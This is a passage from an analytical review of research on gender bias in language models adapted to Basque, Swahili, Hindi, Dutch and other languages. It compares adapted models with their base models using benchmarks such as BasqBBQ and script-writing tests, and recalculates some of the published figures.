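Part of this margin may come from Llama 3 Instruct answering more reliably. Each pronoun had the same number of prompts, so a model that always answers with a list of similar length will give each pronoun about a quarter of all suggestions. Llama 3 Instruct also produced 36 times as many jobs as Llama 3. By the formula above, if neither model had any bias, chance alone would make Llama 3's typical score about six times as high as Llama 3 Instruct's.

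But a model that answers every prompt could still split categories unevenly by gender. It could give men and women equally long lists while recommending engineering to men and cleaning to women. Llama 3 Instruct kept nearly the same gender ratio in every category, which suggests that it treated the pronouns more equally.

The evidence from Alpaca is harder to interpret. The paper describes it as a version of Llama 2 7B, but Stanford built the original Alpaca on the first LLaMA model and released it in March 2023, four months before Llama 2 came out. If the researchers used that release, Alpaca and Llama 2 are not a matched pair.

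These findings limit what the Latxa result implies for newer adapted models. Most people use models with instruction tuning, which may reduce a skew like the one in Latxa 7B. Latxa's English results also may not hold in other languages, since Spanish prompts gave more balanced results than English or German ones for both Llama 3 models. The researchers suggest that this is because Spanish speakers usually leave pronouns out, so a model may pay less attention to them.

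### Earlier research on training in several languages

Before the Latxa comparison, *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023) examined how the mix of training languages affects bias. The study used mBERT, a multilingual encoder with 110 million parameters. An encoder turns a text into numbers that can be used to classify it, here as positive or negative. The researchers gave the models sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as Jewish or Hispanic women. They considered a model more biased the more its predicted probability of a positive sentiment varied between groups.

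They trained one copy of mBERT for the sentiment task on Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish together, and five others on one language each. To study pretraining separately, they also pretrained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text in one or all five languages, then trained each for the same task in a single language.

The results contain 30 comparisons for each type of training, covering five languages, three attributes, and male and female subjects. Multilingual fine-tuning increased the variation between groups in 26 of them. The largest increase was for nationality in Hebrew sentences about women, from 0.078 to 0.202. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect, with 14 increases, 15 decreases and one tie.

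*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) cites research by Levy and colleagues as showing that multilingual fine-tuning can amplify gender bias, but Levy and colleagues measured amplification for race, religion and nationality, not for gender as a separate attribute. They analyzed gender separately and found no significant difference between men and women, possibly because they had only 54 sentences. When the sentences also mentioned race, religion or nationality, the predictions for men and women differed significantly in many languages.

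This design shows that the languages used in fine-tuning can affect bias, but it does not test adaptation to one language. The fine-tuning taught the models to classify sentiment, whereas language adaptation is meant to improve their command of a language. Bias was also not measured before fine-tuning, because mBERT could not yet classify sentiment. The copies trained on a single language were usually the less biased ones, so the results give no reason to think that concentrating on one language strengthens stereotypes.

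Differences in the type of text may explain some of the amplification. The English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews. With only the Amazon reviews, multilingual fine-tuning changed the predictions less.

A later experiment on larger models offers some indirect support for the idea that training on one language strengthens stereotypes. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models on one European language each and a sixth on an equal mixture of all five. Each model saw about 52 billion tokens. On translated versions of two bias tests covering nine kinds of bias, including gender, the multilingual model was less biased than the five single-language models, but it also had a larger vocabulary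 and about 200 million more parameters. The support is indirect because all six models were trained from scratch, whereas an adapted model starts with what its base model has learned.

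## The case that adapted models mostly keep the bias of the model they came from

Developers try to preserve most of what a base model knows when they adapt it, so the adapted model may also keep its gender bias. In *BasqBBQ*, Zulaika and Saralegi (2025) measured how much social bias passes from a base model to its Basque version and concluded that adaptation had only a limited effect on that bias.

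One comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-eus-8B, the model adapted from it. After adaptation, the gender bias score moved slightly closer to zero, mainly because the model answered "unknown" more often. When it did choose between the people in a question, about 55% of its choices fitted the stereotype, the same as before adaptation.

Adapted models plausibly keep most of their original bias because adaptation adds relatively little training. Corral and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on a total of 7.2 billion tokens, making four passes over about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque and 300 million of English. Meta had originally trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as many. But the additional training greatly improved the model's Basque, so it could have changed the model's associations too.

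### How BasqBBQ measures bias

BasqBBQ is a Basque version of BBQ, a set of 58,492 English multiple-choice questions. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases each question on a documented stereotype in the United States. In one of the gender items, a girl and a boy stay behind after their first middle-school maths class to talk to the teacher. The model must choose who is bad at maths from "the girl", "the boy" and a phrase such as "unknown". This context is ambiguous because the text contains no evidence about either child, so the correct answer is "unknown".

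The clarified context adds that the boy found the class too easy and asked to move to advanced maths, while the girl was afraid of failing. The correct answer is now "the girl", which fits the stereotype. In another version the children swap roles, and the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

Each context also comes with the opposite question, here "Who is good at maths?", so that a model that only prefers the word "girl" doesn't appear to hold the stereotype. Such a model would choose the girl both times, which fits the stereotype in one case and contradicts it in the other, and the two answers would cancel out.

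For the Basque version, Zulaika and Saralegi translated the items with the machine translator Elia and had native speakers correct the results. They used traditional Basque names, added a non-binary option to the gender category and consulted sociologists about which groups Basque stereotypes target. They dropped religion because too few of its items suited Basque society. This left 215 templates in eight categories. A program fills the templates with different names and groups, and the 50 gender templates produce 5,632 questions, half of them ambiguous.

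The researchers use a separate bias score for each type of context. Suppose a model answers $N$ ambiguous questions, giving $n_{\text{st}}$ answers that fit the stereotype and $n_{\text{non}}$ that go against it. Its score, as a percentage, is

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{ambiguous}}=100\times\frac{n_{\text{non}}-n_{\text{st}}}{N}.$$

In the clarified context, the score compares the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer goes against the stereotype with its accuracy on those whose correct answer fits it:

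$$\text{Bias}_{\text{clarified}}=100\times(\text{Acc}_{\text{non}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{st}}).$$

Negative scores mean stereotyped answers in both cases, though Parrish and colleagues use the opposite sign. A score near 0 can mean that a model has little bias or that it is guessing, as Latxa 7B may have been, since its accuracy was close to chance.

### The matched pair in Basque

Neither model had instruction tuning, so Zulaika and Saralegi put four solved examples in each prompt to show the format. They took the examples from bias categories other than the one they were testing. Both models answered the same Basque questions.

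| Result in Basque | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-eus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous bias | −8.98 | −7.07 |
| Gender, clarified bias | −5.54 | −4.33 |
| Gender, ambiguous accuracy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gender, clarified accuracy | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All categories, ambiguous bias | −7.32 | −8.56 |
| All categories, clarified bias | −5.18 | −3.12 |

Both gender scores moved towards zero, but the average ambiguous score across all eight categories moved away from it. On their own, the gender scores suggest that adaptation slightly reduced the bias. The accuracy figures suggest another explanation for the results on the ambiguous questions.

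The following calculation uses the published figures but is not from the paper. "Unknown" is always the correct answer to an ambiguous question, so an accuracy of 0.10 means that Llama 3.1 chose a person in 90 of every 100 cases. Llama-eus did so in 70. Dividing the bias score by these numbers gives the tilt towards the stereotype among the answers that named someone:

$$\frac{8.98}{90}\approx 10.0\%\quad\text{before adaptation},\qquad \frac{7.07}{70}\approx 10.1\%\quad\text{after}.$$

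Per 100 ambiguous questions, the answers were approximately as follows.

| Answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-eus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Unknown | 10 | 30 |

Llama-eus gave fewer stereotyped answers, but its answers against the stereotype fell in almost the same proportion. A tilt of 10% means that 55% of the choices fitted the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues found that, over all their categories, between 56% and 77% of their models' wrong answers to ambiguous English questions fitted the stereotype.

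The published score may be the better measure of harm. Parrish and colleagues multiply the tilt by the share of answers that name someone, because a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often. By that standard Llama-eus improved, since its users would see 11 fewer stereotyped answers per 100 questions. The tilt is more useful for finding out whether adaptation changed the association between a gender and a trait, and the tilt hardly changed.

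This result has limited precision, however. Each model answered 2,816 ambiguous gender questions. If the questions were independent, the change in tilt would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so adaptation could have raised or lowered the tilt by several points without the test detecting it. The margin is wider because the questions come from only 50 templates and so are not independent, but giving both models the same questions probably narrows it.

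The changes in the published gender scores are also small compared with chance variation. The ambiguous score improved by 1.9 points and the clarified score by 1.2 points. Under the same assumption, the standard errors of these changes are about 2.4 and 2.1 points.

### Larger changes outside gender

Gender had the smallest change in ambiguous bias of the eight categories. Applying the same calculation to the others gives a less stable picture.

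| Category | Ambiguous bias, Llama 3.1 8B | Ambiguous bias, Llama-eus-8B | Tilt before | Tilt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | −8.98 | −7.07 | 10% | 10% |
| Age | −5.17 | −8.06 | 8% | 17% |
| Disability | −17.14 | −10.48 | 24% | 16% |
| Nationality | −12.40 | −7.54 | 20% | 12% |
| Physical appearance | −8.20 | −12.90 | 13% | 23% |
| Race and ethnicity | −2.59 | −7.76 | 4% | 10% |
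| Socio-economic status | −2.42 | −8.34 | 3% | 10% |
| Sexual orientation | −1.64 | −6.31 | 3% | 10% |

The tilt grew in five categories and shrank in two, and its average rose from about 11% to 14%. Some of these changes may be noise, especially for sexual orientation, which has only 428 ambiguous questions. Race and ethnicity has 11,064, so chance is less likely to explain the change there, although those questions all come from 28 templates. The claim that adapted models mostly keep the base model's bias therefore fits the gender result better than the results as a whole.

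The average clarified score also overstates the improvement. It went from −5.18 to −3.12, mostly because the physical appearance score went from −5.68 to 6.95. In that category, Llama-eus had become more accurate when the correct answer went against the stereotype, which is a bias in the other direction. Without physical appearance, the average improved only from −5.11 to −4.56.

Similar changes could cancel out within the gender category. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) scored each stereotype separately in a Filipino version of BBQ. One of the models tested was Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B-IT, a Llama model that its developers trained further on Southeast Asian languages. In ambiguous contexts, on a scale where 1 is fully stereotyped, the model scored 0.57 for the idea that women are more emotional than men and 0.29 for the idea that women are homemakers and men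 providers. If adaptation had strengthened one stereotype in Llama-eus and weakened another, the overall gender tilt could have stayed at 10%.

Gamboa and colleagues also suggest that bias in a language may increase with the amount of training in it, which conflicts with the idea that adapted models simply inherit their bias. Of the three models they tested, the Llama-based one was trained on the most Filipino text, at least 1.24 billion tokens. It had the highest accuracy and had high bias scores on the widest range of prompts. But they did not test the Llama model it came from, which may have been equally biased, and the other two models differ from it in more than their Filipino training.

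### How much the prompt examples matter

Zulaika and Saralegi repeated the test with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. They report these results as averages over all categories.

| Examples in the prompt | Ambiguous bias, Llama 3.1 8B | Ambiguous bias, Llama-eus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.38 | −1.57 |
| 2 | −7.14 | −6.86 |
| 4 | −7.32 | −8.56 |
| 6 | −10.59 | −9.69 |

Llama-eus had the worse average only with four examples, the number used for the main results, so the rise in average bias after adaptation is not a stable finding. For both models, going from no examples to six made a much larger difference than adaptation did at any point in the table.

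The choice of examples mattered too. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced half the examples with questions from Belebele, a general reading test. With four examples, this moved the Llama-eus score from −8.56 to −13.83. That shift is more than four times the difference between the two models in the main test, although the researchers conclude that the choice of examples does not meaningfully affect the results.

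Scores can also vary randomly between runs. Gamboa and colleagues ran their test 50 times with different random seeds, and scores for the stereotype about women and emotion ranged from −1 to 1. Averaging over 50 templates would reduce this variation, and always choosing the most probable answer would eliminate it. Still, a difference of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that two models differ.

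### Comparisons that change more than the adaptation

The conclusion that adaptation had a limited effect rests partly on a comparison between English and Basque. Zulaika and Saralegi tested Llama 3.1 on the original English BBQ and Llama-eus on a Basque translation of it. Llama 3.1 averaged −15.13 on ambiguous questions and −3.96 on clarified ones, while Llama-eus averaged −11.53 and −3.12. They infer that adaptation transfers the overall bias from English to Basque, although some categories differ considerably.

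This comparison changes both the model and the test language. The gender scores are similar, at −3.77 for Llama 3.1 in English and −4.51 for Llama-eus in Basque, but Llama 3.1 answered "unknown" to 31% of the ambiguous questions and Llama-eus to 61%. Among the answers that named someone, the gender bias was about 5% for Llama 3.1 and 12% for Llama-eus. The difference could come from adaptation, the switch to Basque or both. Separating the two effects would require Llama 3.1's answers to the same Basque questions.

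Those answers exist for the questions adapted to Basque society, because the researchers tested Llama 3.1 on them in both languages.

| Model and test language | Average ambiguous bias | Gender, ambiguous bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B in English | −17.53 | −7.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Basque | −7.32 | −8.98 |
| Llama-eus-8B in Basque | −8.56 | −7.07 |

The whole reduction in average bias appeared when the unadapted model switched from English to Basque (top to middle row), and adaptation then reversed a little of it (bottom row). Comparing only the top and bottom rows therefore makes adaptation seem to halve the bias. Zulaika and Saralegi recognize this problem and conclude that Llama 3.1 behaves differently in Basque than in English and that Llama-eus inherits the Basque behaviour.

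Latxa 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, the largest models in the study, had nearly equal average scores on ambiguous questions, −17.68 and −16.99. This is not strong evidence of inheritance, because this version of Latxa was adapted from Llama 2, which the researchers did not test.

The two models' gender answers were also less similar than their averages. Llama 3.1 70B correctly chose "unknown" for 76% of the ambiguous gender questions, and Latxa 70B for 37%. When the models chose a person instead, Llama 3.1 followed the stereotype more, with a tilt of about 33% compared with about 9% for Latxa.

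Better support comes from the minimal differences that Sainz and colleagues measured between Llama 3.1 Instruct and Latxa 3.1, which are a matched pair.

### Bias in generated text

A multiple-choice test may miss biases that appear when a model writes freely. *Are Social Biases in LLMs Consistent across Generative Tasks?* (Zulaika, Saralegi and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces BasqBBG, which uses BasqBBQ's material for writing tasks such as continuing a story. It covers eight bias categories, including a new one on feminism. A language model labels whether each text is biased and in which direction. On two tasks, agreement between its labels and those of human experts was 0.78 on whether bias was present and 0.92 on its direction. The researchers then used this method on ten more tasks with five models.

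Bias varied widely between tasks and depended more on the model's family than on its size. The Llama-based models had bias levels of 45–50%, compared with at most 20% for GPT-4o and Kimu-9B, a Basque model based on Google's Gemma. These percentages can't be compared with BasqBBQ scores, because stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers cancel out in BasqBBQ. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* also found that story-writing and multiple-choice tests gave inconsistent results for the same models.

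The difference between the families is what one would expect if adapted models keep their base model's bias. According to the model card *Gemma-Kimu-9b-it*, developers at Orai NLP Technologies made Kimu by continuing to train Gemma 2 9B on the same 521-million-word Basque corpus that Corral and colleagues used for Llama-eus. Training on that corpus evidently does not necessarily make a model highly biased.

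But a model's family includes more than its original pretraining. Kimu's developers did not do their own instruction tuning. They took the difference between the parameters of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma and those of the plain version, and added it to the model they had trained on Basque. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\theta_{\text{Kimu}}=\theta_{\text{Basque}}+(\theta_{\text{Gemma instruct}}-\theta_{\text{Gemma}}).$$

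Kimu thus received the effects of Google's instruction tuning and preference alignment as well as its pretraining, and any of these could explain its low bias. *DIPLomA* (Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi, 2025) describes this merging method and reports that it improves both safety and instruction following in Basque. Safety is broader than gender bias, so the improvement does not show which part of Kimu's training explains its low bias.

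The BasqBBG percentages are consistent with adapted models inheriting bias from their base models, but they do not measure that inheritance, because they combine several kinds of bias and compare families of models rather than an adapted model with its base. A closer test would give the same Basque tasks to Kimu and to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma, and score gender bias separately.

### What instruction tuning leaves in place

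Research on English models suggests that a bias can survive further training with its pattern almost unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied how different kinds of prompts affect a model's bias, but it also compared Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with their instruction-tuned versions.

The researchers used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 English sentences with the same pronoun task as WinoMT. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation for a masculine pronoun than for a feminine one. Across occupations, the differences before instruction tuning correlated with those after it at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

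The size of the bias changed more than its pattern. The average absolute difference fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points for Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon. The high correlations show that the models kept the same relative associations, but not that the associations stayed equally strong, because a uniform reduction would not lower a correlation. If instruction tuning halved the difference for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1.

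Earlier studies of encoders mostly found that bias before fine-tuning poorly predicted bias afterwards. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because those studies used different measures before and after. Their own comparison uses the same measure both times.

None of this training was language adaptation. The test was in English, the stereotypes came from US labour statistics, and general instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests rather than teaching it about another society. The closest parallel is a model such as *N-ATLaS-LLM*, which its developers adapted by instruction tuning alone. Continued pretraining on Basque news and web pages gives a model far more opportunity to learn new associations between gender and work.

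The translation results of Murillo and colleagues suggest that it can have a larger effect. As before, $r_1$ is Llama's correlation with Basque employment and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two models' feminine shares. If both cover the same occupations, Latxa's own correlation with employment cannot exceed

$$r_1r_{12}+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_{12}^2)}.$$

With $r_{12}=0.98$, the correlation for translation into Spanish could be at most 0.263 for the 8B model and 0.405 for the 70B model. The actual correlations were 0.270 and 0.409, so Latxa's choices must have correlated less closely with Llama's than Falcon's choices before instruction tuning did with its choices afterward. In French, the gains were small enough to be possible even at 0.98. Latxa's better command of Basque may account for some of the change in Spanish.

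## The case that the content of the adaptation data decides

If a model learns whatever its new text contains, the effect of language adaptation on gender patterns depends on who appears in that text and what they do. Training one Swahili version of a model on football reports and another on advice for new mothers could then shift their gender patterns in opposite directions. This would explain why studies of adapted models disagree.

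The main evidence comes from UlizaLlama3, which was tuned mostly on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers. When Kazemi and colleagues had models write scripts instead of answering questions, UlizaLlama3 moved towards women, while the other seven models moved towards men, six of them significantly.

### Direct questions and written scripts

Kazemi and colleagues recruited their 695 survey respondents through Facebook, with 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents rated 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities, such as grocery shopping, from −2 ("almost always done by men") to +2 ("almost always done by women"). The answers reflect perceptions, although the American answers correlated at 0.95 with labour statistics. In India the correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.89 for five formal-sector occupations.

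The researchers then put the same 22 questions to five general models (GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral Small) and three adapted ones (UlizaLlama3, N-ATLaS and the Indian model Sarvam-M). They also asked each model for scripts and other media featuring, for example, "an American person working as a medical doctor". GPT-4o-mini placed the direct answers on the survey's scale and classified each script's protagonist as a man (−2), a woman (+2) or unclear (0). Two human annotators both saw a definite man or woman in 71 of the scripts they checked, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs in 69 of those.

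A regression estimated how much the score changes when a model moves from answering to writing:

$$s=\beta\cdot\text{script}+\alpha_{\text{model}}+\gamma_{\text{role}}+\delta_{\text{country}}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $s$ is the score of one response, "script" is 1 for a script and 0 for a direct answer, and the next three terms absorb differences between models, roles and countries. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.10 to −0.34. Part of this effect could come from the scoring, because a direct answer can take a middle value such as −1 but a protagonist cannot. When the researchers reduced the direct answers to the three values a protagonist can take, the estimate was −0.54 and only borderline significant.

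The general models' direct answers matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. Averaged over the roles, the workers were 44% male in these answers and 66% male in the scripts. Studies of film and television have found a male share of about 75%. The largest change was for cooks, from 16% to 79% male, but the 79% may be too high because of a mix-up between cooks and police officers in the Yoruba translation.

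Instructions did not reliably correct the scripts. When the researchers asked for balanced representation, or told the models not to default to a man, every model except UlizaLlama3 overcorrected towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. Asking for realistic demographics avoided the overcorrection but did not reliably improve the match with the survey.

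### The language of the prompt

The shift towards men was much larger in some languages than in others. The male shares below count an unclear protagonist as half male.

| Country | Prompt language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, scripts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya | Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
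| United States | English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya | English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria | English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
| India | English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

The shifts in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili were clearly significant, and each was significantly larger than the shift in English for the same country. The shift in Hausa did not differ from the shift in English. An English-only test would therefore have missed most of the effect outside the United States.

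Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the media they learned from. They cite an analysis of about 4,000 Bollywood scripts in which men were mentioned alongside occupations three to five times as often as women in nearly every decade. In a sample of 232 Nigerian films, only 18% of female characters had paid work. If film scripts make up much of the Hindi and Yoruba text that models train on, the content of that text could explain the shift. But the researchers did not examine any model's training data.

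The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The Hindi example calls the protagonist a *vyakti* ("person"), a grammatically masculine noun, and uses masculine verb forms. The Hausa example asks for "some Nigerians" working as doctors, and the plural avoids the masculine form that Hausa would need for one unspecified Nigerian. These differences could lead to more men in the Hindi scripts and a more even gender split in the Hausa ones. They cannot explain the large shift in Yoruba, which has no masculine or feminine forms.

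Yoruba pronouns do not show gender, and the human annotators read the scripts in English translation, where a translator usually has to choose "he" or "she". If the translations favoured "he", the annotators' agreement with GPT-4o-mini would not show that the protagonist was a man in the original.

There are two more reasons to read the table with caution. First, the direct questions were in English except for the role, which was in the local language, while the script prompts were entirely in the local language. The Hindi shift therefore involves a change of both task and language. Second, the English scripts have exactly the same male share for all four countries, which suggests that one pooled figure appears four times. If so, the male share of Indian protagonists in English scripts could be higher or lower than 51.3%.

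### The adapted models against their base models

Kazemi and colleagues compare UlizaLlama3 (+0.26) with N-ATLaS (−0.75), both derived from Llama 3. Their appendix also allows an approximate comparison of each adapted model with its base model.

| Adapted model | Shift | Related general model | Shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UlizaLlama3 | +0.26 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | −1.09 | 1.35 |
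| N-ATLaS | −0.75 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | −1.09 | 0.34 |
| Sarvam-M | −0.26 | Mistral Small | −0.85 | 0.59 |

Each of the three adapted models moved less towards men than its related general model. If the errors are independent, the difference is about five times its standard error for UlizaLlama3, 2.3 times for Sarvam-M and only about equal to it for N-ATLaS. The result for UlizaLlama3 is therefore stronger than its p-value of .050 suggests. That p-value comes from a test of only whether the model moved towards women at all, and it rises to .058 after correction for testing eight models.

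These pairs are imperfectly matched. UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS may come from the base version of Llama 3 rather than the instruction-tuned one. The general models also wrote scripts in all five languages, while each adapted model wrote only in its own. Since the shift depends so much on language, some of the difference could come from the choice of languages.

The results for individual languages allow a rough correction, which is not in the paper. Six models wrote scripts in Swahili, the five general ones and UlizaLlama3, and their average shift was −0.64. If UlizaLlama3 contributed +0.26, the other five averaged

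$$\frac{6\times(-0.64)-0.26}{5}\approx-0.8.$$

The same calculation gives about −1.6 for the general models in Hindi and −0.8 for their average in Hausa and Yoruba. UlizaLlama3 and Sarvam-M therefore still differ greatly from the general models in their own languages, while N-ATLaS, at −0.75, hardly differs.

A positive shift does not necessarily mean that most protagonists were women. When asked directly who decides on large household purchases, UlizaLlama3 leaned strongly towards men (−1.35), but its scripts on the subject averaged 0.00. That average could come from equal numbers of men and women, or from scripts with no clear protagonist. The scripts about earning money are better evidence, because their average rose from −0.75 to +0.28, which requires women to outnumber men by 14 percentage points.

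Neither role is related to pregnancy. If the training conversations caused these changes, they probably made the model more likely to write about women in general, rather than teaching it that Kenyan women earn the household's money.

### What the three adapted models learned from

Kazemi and colleagues attribute the contrast between UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS to content because, they say, the two models share a base architecture and a localisation strategy. But the localisation strategies they describe are different. UlizaLlama3 went through continued pretraining and then tuning on conversations from its field, whereas N-ATLaS had only instruction tuning, mostly on machine-translated text. The two models also work in different languages, so they differ in at least their training stages, language and content.

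The makeup of UlizaLlama3's training data is also uncertain. Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* (2024) explains that the organization pretrained Llama 3 on each language, merged the models and fine-tuned the result. It intended the model to answer questions on PROMPTS, its health platform for mothers. The news site Context reported that PROMPTS had previously sent pre-written automated replies. Neither account gives the share of maternal health conversations in the training data.

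That share could be well below 100%. The first UlizaLlama, built on Llama 2, learned to answer general Swahili queries before its developers specialized it for maternal health. Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* lists 321.5 million tokens of Swahili for continued pretraining, followed by instructions in Swahili and English, and recommends the model for fields including farming and tourism. If UlizaLlama3 was trained the same way, general Swahili text could account for some of its behaviour.

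N-ATLaS fits the content view reasonably well. Awarri Technologies collected existing instruction datasets and translated them with Google Translate and GPT models, then added synthetic examples based on Nigerian news sites. Translation mostly preserves the people in an example and their jobs, so N-ATLaS may have been trained on much the same gender patterns as the general models. But its similar shift could equally mean that instruction tuning changes little, whatever the examples contain.

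The developers' own bias ratings are inconclusive. Human annotators gave N-ATLaS 1.11 out of 5 for "bias/fairness" in Hausa and 2.23 in Yoruba. If higher scores mean fairer answers, N-ATLaS did worse in Hausa, yet the models in Kazemi and colleagues' test moved much less towards men in Hausa. The ratings also cover every kind of bias, and only 140 evaluations were in Hausa.

Sarvam-M is harder to explain by the content of its adaptation data. Sarvam AI's technical post *Sarvam-M* describes a set of 3.7 million prompts. The company used about a third of them to create answers in Indian languages, and Hindi made up 28% of that portion. It screened for bias about politics, ideology, region, culture, nationality and race, and rewrote the 0.5% of examples it flagged. The list did not include gender. The company also rewrote about 5% of the answers to suit an Indian context, and later used reinforcement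 learning to improve maths, programming and instruction following.

That description doesn't suggest that the data features unusually many women, yet Sarvam-M moved far less towards men in Hindi than the general models did. Its data could contain a balance of men and women that the company never measured. Or the tuning could have changed how the model writes stories, perhaps by leaving more protagonists without a clear gender. The content explanation for UlizaLlama3 would be more convincing if it also accounted for this case. Jacaranda Health has also released Hausa and Yoruba models, and comparing them with N-ATLaS would at least remove the difference in language.

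### Different texts in the same language

Changing the text while keeping the language constant gives a more direct test. Faber (2026), in *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, further trained the encoder BERTje on 1.26 million words from the feminist magazine *LOVER*. BERTje had already been trained to predict hidden words in Dutch novels, news and Wikipedia, so better Dutch is unlikely to explain any change.

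Faber hid the first word of sentences such as "___ is a notary" for 500 occupations with gender-neutral titles. The bias score is the larger of the two gender probabilities divided by the smaller:

$$\text{Bias score}=\frac{\max(P_{\text{male}},P_{\text{female}})}{\min(P_{\text{male}},P_{\text{female}})}.$$

A score of 1 means both genders are equally likely. A second test used the sentence "The ___ is a notary" and compared the Dutch words for man and woman.

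| Test | Median score before | Median score after | Sentences favouring the male word, before | Sentences favouring the male word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He or she | 56.3 | 1.9 | 491 | 317 |
| Man or woman | 27.3 | 5.0 | 493 | 493 |

Training on the magazine greatly weakened the model's preference for men, at least in these sentences. In the sentence about notaries, for example, the model favored "he" over "she" by 49 to 1 before the training and favored neither afterward. A few years of one magazine were enough to change the pronouns, which partly answers the argument that adaptation adds too little text to change a model's associations.

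But the change was mostly general. At least 250 of the 500 occupations ended with a he-or-she score of 1.9 or less, and the magazine mentions only 151 of the 500, so at least 99 of the low-scoring occupations never appear in it. BERTje therefore could not have learned only which jobs the magazine's women do. It probably learned that female pronouns are common, because the magazine uses *hij* ("he") about as often as *zij* ("she"), and uses *ze*, which can mean "she" or "they", more than twice as often as the two together.

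More text about women does not automatically reverse every gender association. Some associations with women grew stronger. For fashion models, the preference for "she" rose from 10:1 to 35:1. In the man-or-woman test, the word for "man" remained more likely than the word for "woman" for 493 occupations, even though the magazine uses the word for "woman" far more often.

The study had no control text, so the feminist content may not have caused the reduction in bias. Faber cites an earlier thesis by Nastas (2025), in which further training on children's stories also reduced BERTje's bias. When Nastas randomly swapped the genders in half the stories, which should have balanced them further, the resulting model no longer differed significantly from the original BERTje. The swaps may have introduced grammatical errors, and the test set was small. Still, the results suggest that the score depends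 on more than the balance of men and women in the text.

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 works of fiction from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned separate models on the books of each decade. The models' portrayals of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion changed with the decade, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. The researchers conclude that the biases came mainly from the books rather than from the models' architecture or original training.

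Because each decade's books act as a control for the others, this is stronger evidence for the content view than a single before-and-after comparison. It is less clear how well the result carries over to language adaptation. A model fine-tuned on novels from the 1950s learns to imitate their style, including how they portray women. Developers adapt a Basque model on text from many sources, which has no single style or period for the model to imitate.

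### From a corpus to a model's output

Researchers need access to the training data to trace a gender pattern to its source. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, used OLMo 7B, a model whose developers published its entire training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then generated more than three million texts about the same occupations with OLMo and two instruction-tuned versions of it.

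Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. The most female was homemaker, at 85%. For most occupations, women were rarer in the corpus than in the US workforce, so typically female work looked almost balanced. In cleaning, for instance, the average distance from an equal split was 0.02, compared with 0.37 in construction, where 0.5 would mean that only one gender appears.

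The researchers compared the share of texts associated with women in the output, $G_o$, with the share in the corpus, $T_o$, for each occupation $o$:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}(G_o-T_o).$$

OLMo's average was slightly negative, meaning that the model writes about women slightly less than even its training text does. The model's gender shares across occupations correlated strongly with those in the corpus, and changing the prompts or sampling settings made little difference. Instruction tuning made women more visible in the output, but stereotyped associations between genders and occupations persisted.

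OLMo learned everything from Dolma, so its gender patterns had to come from there in some form. The useful finding is that simple word counts predict them. An adapted model has learned from two bodies of text, and the first is usually far larger. Counts from the Basque text alone might therefore predict the adapted model's choices poorly, even if that text affected them.

Word counts also predict poorly in some settings. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. When a speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation needs *diventato* for a man or *diventata* for a woman. The study compared the form the system chose with how often each form occurred in its training data. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of these occurrences.

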